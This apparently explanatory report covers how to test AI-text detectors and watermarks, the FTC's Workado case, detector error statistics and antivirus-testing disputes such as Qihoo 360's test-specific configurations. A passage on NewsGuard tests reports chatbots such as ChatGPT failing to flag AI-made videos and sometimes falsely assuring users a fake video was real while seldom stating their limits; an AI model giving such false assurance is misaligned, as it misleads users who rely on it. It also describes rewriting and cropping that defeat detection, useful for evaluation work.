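The fourth row is the hardest because it depends on how Anthropic assigns its secret keys. If it used a different key for each customer, it could find out who had generated a text by trying each key until one fitted. The text would contain no name or account number, and no outside test could distinguish this arrangement from one with a single key for everybody. Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user. That may well be true, but neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove their case with samples of text.

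A security firm could inspect Anthropic's handling of its keys now if Anthropic let it in, so it is slightly too strong to call claims about that handling untestable until audit bodies exist. But the public would have little basis for judging the firm's report, because there is no accredited body or agreed procedure for such an inspection.

Watermarking of AI-written code shows why some tests need the vendor's help. Anthropic promises on its help page that all text from supported models is watermarked, but wrote in an August post that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one exact term will do. This could mean that the software turns the watermark off when the choice of words falls below some threshold, or only that a word with no alternatives can't carry a signal. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no vendor discloses whether it uses such a threshold or how much of its output falls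 below it. A company that wants to find AI-written code in its own products would need this information.

### Why Google's test doesn't settle the matter for Claude

Anthropic supports its assurance about quality by citing Google's tests of SynthID-Text and its own internal testing, for which it gives no figures. Google's largest test compared nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot. Google randomly assigned users' queries to the model with or without the watermark and counted how often users pressed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant.

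This is good evidence about Gemini. Google assigned the queries at random, so the two groups should have differed only by chance, and a test this large could pick up a small drop in satisfaction. But Google ran the test itself and published only the totals. The two percentages are also hard to interpret. Dathathri and colleagues describe both rates as shares of all feedback, so the two must add up to 100%, and a rise of 0.01 points in one should mean an equal fall in the other. The figures would fit if they were relative changes and users pressed thumbs-up about twice as often as thumbs-down, but Google has not published the counts that would confirm this.

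Google's result is weaker evidence about Claude, which is a different model. Anthropic also says only that it uses "a version of" SynthID-Text, which has two main configurations. Google tested the one described earlier, in which each match of the tournament has two competitors. The other has more than two, which makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat lowers the quality of the text. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of randomness, which fits the two-competitor version. If Claude uses that version, there is a good mathematical reason to expect the same result. Google's test wouldn't apply if Claude used the other.

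Outsiders can't find out which configuration Claude uses. Anthropic could largely settle the question of quality by releasing answers from the same Claude model with the watermark on and off. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this would take little work, since Anthropic would only have to change a setting to produce the answers. Google's test has no bearing on the fifth assurance, because users' ratings don't show whether a detector can still find the mark after editing.

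### Precise claims in US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a long-standing policy that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim about a product before making it. A company without one violates the policy even if the claim turns out to be true. The policy usually doesn't cover vague praise, because such praise contains nothing definite to prove.

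The FTC applied the rule to an AI detector in 2025. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold tools for writing marketing copy and a detector that it advertised as 98.3% accurate. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries, essays and other material, and that the tool recognised text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Workado also marketed a way to evade detection, advertising that a "pro" version could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

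According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with no blog posts and no text from Claude or Bard. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic writing. They had also tested other kinds of text and published those results:

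| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text, the figure Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that wasn't academic | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI text detected | 53.2% |

The FTC alleged that Workado never tested the detector on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that its customers submitted. Workado had an answer to the second of the seven questions, but for the wrong kind of content.

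The FTC itself was careless with the numbers. When it announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the true-positive rate, the share of AI texts that the detector flagged. A coin toss would also flag half of the human texts. If the 74.5% accuracy figure came from the same test, with equal numbers of AI and human texts, the detector flagged only about 4% of the human texts, which is far better than a coin toss. Its accuracy was still well below 98.3%, and it missed nearly half of the AI texts.

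### What the order required

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, bars the company from claiming anything about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The evidence must also be recent enough, which matters for a detector because new models keep appearing. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* describes this requirement as a duty to repeat the tests and keep the software up to date.

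Workado must keep its test data and plans, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, its reasons for believing the test data suits the expected use, and its counts of right and wrong answers. A buyer could ask any detector company for the same records. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine, although a violation can cost up to $53,088.

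The public may never see the evidence. When the FTC invited comments in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), it said Workado would have to post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, though it still refers to a provision of that name. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined, replying that evidence can include independent tests and that the order already offered enough protection. Workado can therefore test its own product, provided the tests meet professional standards.

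The case also shows that enforcing the law this way can encourage vague claims. Workado had called its checker "one of the most trusted" as well as 98% accurate, but the FTC's charge covered only the accuracy claim. A company can thus reduce its legal risk by gathering better evidence or, more cheaply, by making vaguer claims. Buyers can discourage this by refusing to pay for a detector unless the contract states its error rates.

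### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

In October 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed two much larger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A source told Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*) that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

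A subpoena gathers evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law. The reports link the investigation to security incidents and don't mention watermarks. Still, an agency with subpoena power can compare a company's advertising with its internal test results, which outside researchers can see only if the company agrees.

State governments have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Sam Altman, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses both of "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT was safe while hiding serious risks. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, and they seek penalties, damages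 and changes to the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states have a harder claim to disprove than the FTC had with Workado. The FTC could compare Workado's 98.3% figure with the results of a published test. "Safe" has no such figure, and ChatGPT can be safe for most users while doing serious harm to a few. The states will have to show what OpenAI's statements led people to believe and that the product fell short of those beliefs.

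## Measuring whether a detector works

Workado's 98.3% figure came from a real test, but the test used the wrong kind of writing. To find out whether a detector works for a particular buyer, a tester has to collect suitable texts of known origin, run them through the detector and count the false positives and false negatives. The counting is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, in choosing the texts and the threshold.

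### Choosing the texts

The tester should gather the texts without the vendor's help, from the kind of writing the buyer wants to check. A vendor that supplies the texts can pick ones its detector handles well, or ones it used in training.

Testing a detector requires texts whose origin is certain, and a second detector can't establish that. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. The two detectors gave different results for 118 articles. In 108 of those, Pangram flagged AI and GPTZero didn't. Either Pangram raised false alarms or GPTZero missed AI text, and the comparison can't show which.

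Testers therefore usually use human texts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, used 495 passages that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used abstracts that the American journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018.

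Old texts have a drawback as test material, because people may write differently now. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts from four fields. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the recent authors probably used AI, while others may have picked up its style, and nobody knows how many flags were wrong. A tester could get recent human texts by having people write under supervision, though this costs far more than downloading an archive.

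The AI texts should come from several companies' models. A post-hoc detector claimed to recognise AI writing in general should flag them all, while one claimed to recognise only its own firm's output should flag only that firm's texts. Rival output can be harder for the second kind to rule out than human work, as it was for OpenAI's DALL·E 3 detector.

Texts with mixed authorship need a decision before the test starts. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish the prose of each abstract. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. For a journal that bans AI, these are true-positive rates. For a university that lets students polish their work with AI, they are the rates at which the detectors would flag permitted work. (The instructions asked the model for some rewriting, so the rates for correcting grammar alone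 may be lower.)

### Fixing the threshold in advance

GPTZero labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and gives its confidence as low, medium or high. A tester can count only confident "AI" verdicts as flags or include the doubtful ones. When *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tried both rules on essays from before ChatGPT, the looser one raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold. A vendor that picks the rule after the test could quote the false-positive rate from the strict rule and the true-positive rate from the loose one. The tester should write down one rule before the test and use it for both rates.

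The choice of threshold can also make a detector look more accurate than it would be in use. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages and matching AI text. For their main results, they chose the threshold that best separated human from AI text for each detector in each genre, using the same passages they then scored. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. Jabarian and Imas acknowledge that this let every detector perform at its best, and they also tried fixed thresholds. A school can't tune a detector this way because it doesn't know which of its essays are AI-written.

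The remedy is to set the threshold on one group of texts and count the errors on another. Nakajima and Mizuno used 30,925 abstracts to find thresholds at which their own detectors would flag 1% of human writing, then measured the errors on different abstracts. A detector trained on many models' output flagged 0.8% of the new human-written abstracts, so its threshold worked about as intended.

Jabarian and Imas also propose a fair way to compare products, which they call a policy cap. The buyer states the highest false-positive rate it will accept, say 0.5%, and the tester adjusts every detector to stay below it. The best detector is the one that then catches the most AI text. At the 0.5% cap, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably.

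### Breaking down the results

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of text. In Epoch AI's test, the detector Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, or 4%. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, which put the false-positive rate at 10% for fiction and about 1% for blogs and science. A literary magazine that relied on the average would wrongly accuse more than twice as many writers as it expected.

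The length of the text also matters. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, but fewer than 0.5% of novel excerpts, which averaged nearly 1,000. Subject can matter even within one type of document. Among the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues checked, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology.

Two separate questions about language are whether a detector is fair to people writing in English as a second language, and whether it works at all in other languages. A well-known 2023 study found that early detectors often flagged second-language writers' English as AI-written. Newer tools seem better. According to *A flag is not a verdict*, Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt tested four tools in 2026 on papers that graduate students had written in English as a second language before 2019, and three of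 the four produced no false positives. For other languages, OpenAI's figures for Spanish and Romanian show how much a watermark's true-positive rate can differ.

Breaking down a detector's error rate by type of text requires a larger sample than measuring its average error rate. Epoch AI found that Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated a particular author. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

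### An experiment on SynthID-Text

For a text watermark, the tester also has to separate the effect of the watermark from the ordinary variation between a model's answers. Nemecek and colleagues did this when they tested SynthID-Text with Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. Only the first answer had the watermark. The second used the same random seed as the first, the number that determines the model's random draws, and the third used a different seed. Comparing the first two answers shows the watermark's effect, while comparing the last two shows how much the model's answers vary without it. The models also attempted 364 programming problems under the same three conditions, ten times each.

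| Measure | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Marked answers' win rate with an AI judge | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Working programs, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Working programs, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose caught, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

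Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The watermark changed perplexity very little, and on Llama its effect was smaller than that of a new seed. The judge had almost no preference. Both results fell within the limits the team had set beforehand.

The results for code were less clear. Gemma's programs worked equally often with and without the watermark. Llama's worked 3.1 percentage points less often with it, which is more than chance would easily explain, and changing the seed caused no comparable drop. The uncertainty range also extended slightly beyond the five-point limit, so the experiment doesn't establish that the watermark is harmless to Llama's code. Still, it gives little support to users' claim that a watermark was bound to ruin code.

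The detection rates in the table are for a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked text. Nemecek and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, which requires no threshold. Guessing would give 50%. For full-length prose the figure was 78% on Gemma and 82% on Llama, but for code it was only 55% and 57%.

Watermarks are harder to detect in code because it leaves the model few choices of token, as described earlier, and because programs are often short. Fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the EU's code of practice exempts text below that length from watermarking. Nearly all of these programs would therefore be exempt, while the 39% figure applies to the shortest prose that the code of practice covers.

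These results apply to the published method, not to Claude, Gemini or any other vendor's product. The team used English prompts, an AI judge instead of people, and a simple detector that averages the scores. Google also distributes a trained detector, which might catch more marked text. The team set the threshold using the two models' own unmarked answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the detector would flag human writers.

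### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector really did catch 39% of AI-made texts and flag 1% of the others. The reliability of its flags would still depend on the base rate. Here are the results for 10,000 texts:

| Base rate | AI-made texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 390 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 81% |
| 1% | 39 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 28% |

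In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When AI-made texts are rare, catching more of them makes a detector's flags more reliable only up to a point. At a base rate of 1%, if a detector caught every AI-made text and flagged 1% of the others, about half of the texts it flagged would be AI-made. If it caught only 39% but cut its false-positive rate to 0.1%, about 80% would be. A school where few students cheat should therefore care most about the false-positive rate.

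A clean result gives the school little evidence that a person wrote the text. At the 10% base rate, the detector leaves 9,520 texts unflagged, and 610 of them, or 6.4%, are AI-made. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a text is AI-made only from 10% to 6.4%.

Few buyers know their base rate, but they can estimate it from the share of texts that the detector flags. If that share is *q*, then

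*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the first row of the table, the detector flags 480 of the 10,000 texts, so *q* is 4.8%. The formula gives (4.8 − 1) / (39 − 1), or 10%. The estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates, and a buyer whose texts differ from those in the test can't rely on it.

Using several detectors leads to more false accusations if a single flag is treated as proof. Nakajima and Mizuno built 23 detectors, one for each of 23 model versions, and set each to flag 1% of human writing. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, at least one would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, of human-written abstracts. Their mistakes partly overlapped, so the actual figure was 11.9%. A teacher who tries one tool after another until something flags the essay runs a similar risk.

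### How many clean results a claim needs

Some tests find no false positives at all. A detector with a false-positive rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent human-written texts without a mistake. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

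With 100 clean results, for instance, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

*Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero because neither flagged any of 200 human texts. By this rule, either detector could still flag up to 1.5% of human writing, or 150 false accusations per 10,000 texts. The uncertainty was much greater when NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five image detectors on 15 authentic photos in spring 2026. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, but so small a test can't rule out a false-positive rate of 18%. (The approximation 3/*n* gives 20%, which is slightly too high for such a small sample.) The test was still large enough to show that ScamAI was unreliable, since it called six of the 15 photos fake.

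The texts also have to be independent. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, which would suggest an upper limit of 0.6% on each detector's false positive rate if the passages were independent. But each author contributed five passages, and a detector that misjudges one may well misjudge the other four. In the worst case, the test amounts to 99 independent results, and the limit rises to 3%.

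A vendor that claims one false positive in 100,000 needs about 300,000 tests without a false positive to support the claim, or about 474,000 tests if one occurs. For a text detector, the main obstacle is the cost of running it, because archives contain plenty of old human writing to test. A watermark vendor can instead calculate its false positive rate by treating the scores in unmarked text as coin tosses. But a repeated phrase produces the same scores each time, so the scores aren't fully independent, and the vendor should check the calculation against real human writing.

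An outsider may not be able to run so many checks. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's public SynthID site bars bulk queries. This limit makes it harder for forgers to experiment with the detector, but it also keeps outsiders from confirming a very low false-positive rate without Google's help.

### Independent tests of text detectors

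Researchers disagree about whether today's detectors work well. Jabarian and Imas concluded in 2025 that most commercial detectors "perform remarkably well". Patrick Traynor and his co-authors judged current detectors neither effective nor robust, according to the University of Florida (2026), where Traynor works.

Much depends on how the AI text came about. Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, and found very different miss rates:

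| AI text | Missed by Pangram |
|---|---|
| Written from a short prompt | 0 of 297 |
| Written in imitation of a particular author | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 from a human abstract | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| Rewritten by Muse-Glimmer from a human abstract | 319 of 400 (80%) |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's results, and the others are Nakajima and Mizuno's. Muse-Glimmer is a model from Meta. Epoch AI also found that all three detectors it tested had the most difficulty with scientific writing, so a journal has more reason than a blog to worry about misses.

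A detector's accuracy figure means little unless we know the mix of texts it was measured on. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It was therefore right about 99.98% of them, which happens to be the accuracy that Pangram advertises. Its accuracy would be the same at a journal that received only human work, but would fall to about 20% if every submission were a Muse-Glimmer rewrite.

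A detector can also stop working when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next release. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 releases, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models that differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. The failures came suddenly rather than gradually as the detectors aged, so a yearly test could miss one for months. It makes more sense to repeat the test whenever a major model comes out, and to include older models, because a detector trained on new ones can fail on the old.

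Detectors also change. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished using it. Their figures are good evidence about that version, which customers can no longer use, but weaker evidence about its replacement.

Heavy rewriting weakens watermarks and makes post-hoc detection harder. When Karr and colleagues put the AI-written abstracts through a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram held up well against a different tool. Both findings can be right, so a vendor that claims its detector withstands rewriting should say which tools it tested and when.

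### Tests of vendors' own checkers

Joint suppliers also offer tools for recognising their own images, video and sound. In August 2026, when EU and California rules on detection took effect, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, tested the tools available to the public. They chose thirteen providers: Adobe, ElevenLabs, Google, Grok, HeyGen, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Suno, Synthesia and TikTok. They left out Anthropic because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

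Seven of the thirteen companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests in all, or about 40 per detector if they were divided equally. Even a perfect score on 40 images is compatible with a miss rate of 7%. The lack of detectors at seven companies is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on sample size.

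The count of seven may be out of date. Simons notes that Google's dedicated site opened to everyone in October, after more than a year in which only selected testers could use it.

A detector that works perfectly on untouched files can fail after ordinary editing. Hiru News' *Meta’s AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Reuters made 40 images with Meta's Muse Image generator and ran them through Meta's new detector. The detector verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after cropping. According to EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy a mark designed to survive common edits. People often crop pictures before sharing them, so the result for cropped images is closer to what a journalist would experience.

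Many people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested how well this works for NewsGuard, using 20 videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They removed the visible Sora logo and asked three chatbots two questions about each video. ChatGPT, also made by OpenAI, failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 37 of 40 answers, Grok in 38, and Gemini in 31. ChatGPT still failed three times when the logo was left in place.

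Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which is harsh, since a refusal misleads nobody. Two questions about one video also aren't independent, so the test provides less evidence than 40 separate videos would. But other journalists have found the same weakness. In The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, ChatGPT failed to recognise an image it had made moments earlier, and RNZ (2025) published similar findings by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP.

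Gemini did better on Google's own images, recognising all five. Google had given it access to the SynthID check for images, and at the time Google claimed to verify only content from its own tools. Five images are far too few to establish a rate, but the contrast suggests that a chatbot needs a working link to a watermark detector.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT's answers mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests, and sometimes gave users false assurance that a fake video was real. OpenAI's public checker couldn't have helped with the Sora videos either, because it still didn't accept video when the EBU reviewed it in September.

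## Keeping the vendor from shaping the test: lessons from antivirus software

A tester who chooses the right texts and fixes the threshold in advance can still get a misleading result if the vendor supplies a better product than its customers receive. Antivirus vendors and the laboratories that test their products have argued about this for decades. Antivirus programs are also similar to AI detectors in many ways. They catch some harmful files, miss others and occasionally flag a harmless one, and users often can't tell when the program has made a mistake.

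### From magazine reviews to laboratories

In the early 1990s, computer magazines compared antivirus programs, but their reviews often contradicted each other. This bothered Andreas Clementi, whose computer caught a virus in 1993. He started investigating the programs himself and later set up the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives with Peter Stelzhammer. The laboratory has published results regularly since 2004, according to its *Anniversary Report 2004-2023* (2024).

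A reviewer could get almost any result by choosing the right method. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (Harley, 2017) describes some tricks that a trade magazine listed in 1993. One was to leave out any feature that the favoured product lacked. Another was to use simulated viruses, which penalises a program for correctly ignoring a harmless imitation and rewards one that raises a false alarm. Harley also mentions two magazines in different countries that used the same test, yet one ranked a product first and the other ranked it last. This could happen without dishonesty, for instance if one magazine cared mostly about detection and the other about false alarms.

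Vendors and researchers also built shared collections of jointly checked viruses. The best known, the WildList, covered viruses that were actually spreading. Virus Bulletin, a British magazine that became a testing body, used it for the VB100 award, introduced in 1998. To pass, a product had to detect every virus on the list without flagging any clean files. Harley thinks such collections are still somewhat useful for pass-or-fail certificates, because a product that misses well-known viruses clearly has a problem. They are much worse for ranking products, since most vendors already have the samples, so the large laboratories collect their own samples. Public collections of AI-written text have the same weakness, because developers may have trained their detectors on them.

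In the early tests, antivirus programs scanned files stored on a disk. Modern programs also look files up in the vendor's online database and monitor running programs, so a scan of stored files tests only part of the product. In 2009 AV-Comparatives introduced tests that expose the whole product, at its default settings, to active threats. SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate recent test, in which the laboratory staged complete break-ins that ended with ransomware and mixed in legitimate files to check for false alarms.

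Whole-product testing makes sense for AI detectors too. A researcher who takes raw scores from a detector's developer interface and picks a threshold may measure results that teachers never see. A test for schools should use the verdict the detector shows teachers.

### Who pays the laboratories

Testing laboratories get much of their money from the companies whose products they test. Harley, who wrote for the antivirus vendor ESET, complains that vendors often have to pay to take part in tests they dislike. One tester charged vendors to see the full report, correct mistakes and obtain the viruses their products had supposedly missed. It also made them sign an agreement that largely prevented them from criticising the test in public.

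Laboratories deal with this conflict in several ways. AV-Comparatives lists the Austrian state, the European Union and the University of Innsbruck among its supporters, and lets vendors and journalists watch its tests. It also runs internal tests for vendors. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, has a separate section on its website for commissioned tests. This helps because, as Harley notes, a client who commissions a test may decide which results become public.

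The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev would prefer the users of a test to pay for it. Harley agrees in principle but doubts that enough of them would. If users don't pay, a laboratory needs rules that it will enforce even against vendors that pay it. Three laboratories had to enforce theirs in 2015.

### The Qihoo 360 case

Qihoo 360, a Chinese company, offered a free antivirus program with four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One engine, QVM, was Qihoo's own, and another came from the Romanian company Bitdefender. On 30 April 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused Qihoo of sending them a product that behaved differently from the one its customers used.

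According to the joint statement quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every product Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as the laboratories could tell, ordinary users in Qihoo's main markets received the product with QVM on and Bitdefender off. Users could change the settings, but most people don't, which is why most tests use the defaults. The laboratories said their data showed that the users' version gave considerably less protection and was more likely to raise false alarms.

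The laboratories discovered this by comparing the submitted products with the ones in general use, and then asked Qihoo to explain. Qihoo confirmed that it had adjusted some settings for the tests, such as turning on the detection of cracked software and directing the program's online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. It also confirmed that the engines were different, but only after several requests.

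The three laboratories revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo's products that year. *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* (Tom's Guide) reports that Qihoo had just tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-TEST comparison.

Qihoo denied manipulating the tests and withdrew from them. It said that it had clearly declared the configuration, and that its own engine was the default because most users' devices had little computing power, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also argued that some add-ons Western laboratories treated as malware were legitimate in China.

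The claim that Qihoo declared its settings may have some merit. A user in the forum thread *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* quotes what appears to be a laboratory's report that Qihoo took part with Bitdefender's engine and without QVM. But telling a laboratory about the settings does little to help someone who sees an award and downloads a program with a different engine.

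The effect of the engine varied over time. In October 2017 AV-TEST tested the same version of Qihoo's Total Security in two configurations. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* shows that it scored 1 out of 6 for protection with the default engine and 4 with engines from Bitdefender and Avira. But in December 2014 a Qihoo product labelled "QVM" had scored 5.5. The version that users had in 2015 may therefore have been fairly good, but nobody could learn that from a test of a different version.

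Qihoo also accused its Chinese competitors Baidu and Tencent. The laboratories found markers in all three companies' products that contained the names of test laboratories, which suggested that the software might behave differently there. BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* reports that the laboratories found no significant advantage from the markers, and that Baidu and Tencent gave acceptable reasons for them. But AV-TEST then found strong evidence that a company other than Qihoo, which it did not name at first, was making its product look faster by skipping files and processes with certain names. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* reports that Tencent also lost rankings. A vendor whose software recognises a test can cheat without sending the tester a special copy, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests.

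### Getting the product as a customer does

The main lesson of the Qihoo case is that testers must get the product the same way customers do. Downloading it from the company's website may not be enough, because Qihoo had also put the test configuration in parts of its websites that appeared to be public. Testers should use the same source as most customers, in the country where most of them live, and compare that copy with those already on people's computers.

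Most AI detectors run on the vendor's servers, so the tester has no copy to inspect. The vendor can see which account sent each text and could run a more expensive model for accounts it knows belong to testers. To check for this, the tester can open several ordinary paid accounts under names the vendor won't recognise, then send the same 100 texts from those accounts and from the official one. Each account should send the texts twice, because some services give slightly different scores each time. If the official account's scores differ from the others' by more than this normal variation, the vendor should explain why.

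### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

A vendor that objects to a test may try to stop it. Harley notes that security companies have long used licences that forbid customers from publishing test results without permission, and that some have refused to license their products to certain testers.

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, ran private tests for individual vendors and also ran public comparisons, selling the reports. After a private test of its product Falcon, the security company CrowdStrike declined to take part in a public comparison planned for 2017, saying that NSS's testing was flawed. NSS replied that a product good enough to sell was good enough to test. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2* recounts that CrowdStrike blocked NSS's attempt to buy Falcon, and that NSS then bought a copy with another company's help. CrowdStrike disconnected that copy from its online service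 before the test was over.

CrowdStrike also asked a federal court in Delaware to block the report. The court refused, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017), and NSS published it that February. Falcon scored 74.17%, while three similar products scored more than 99%.

NSS said it had not counted the unfinished parts of the test as failures, and that Falcon had missed various attacks before the disconnection. But it conceded that Falcon's final rating might have been different if the test had been completed. In May 2019 the two companies settled their lawsuits. NSS retracted the results and called them inaccurate, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). The settlement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the retraction was due to mistakes in the test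 and how much to the need to settle the dispute.

Buying the product through someone else therefore only partly worked. NSS obtained the real product, but CrowdStrike could still switch part of it off. The makers of online AI detectors have even more control, because they can close a tester's account at any time.

### The antitrust suit

In September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO is a non-profit association, founded in 2008, whose members include vendors and testers. In May 2018 it adopted a voluntary testing standard. A laboratory that follows the standard has to notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before a test begins, so that vendors can comment on it. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular method.

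NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who didn't follow the standard, and to use licences that banned independent comparisons. Its complaint cited an email in which a Symantec employee said the company wouldn't deal with such testers. NSS also argued that publishing a test plan in advance let vendors tailor their products to the test.

AMTSO denied the claims. Its president said the standard held both testers and vendors to fair practices and ruled out undisclosed advantages for vendors who paid more. AMTSO also pointed out that an NSS employee had belonged to the group that wrote the standard, according to SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play" business that obtained products by fraud.

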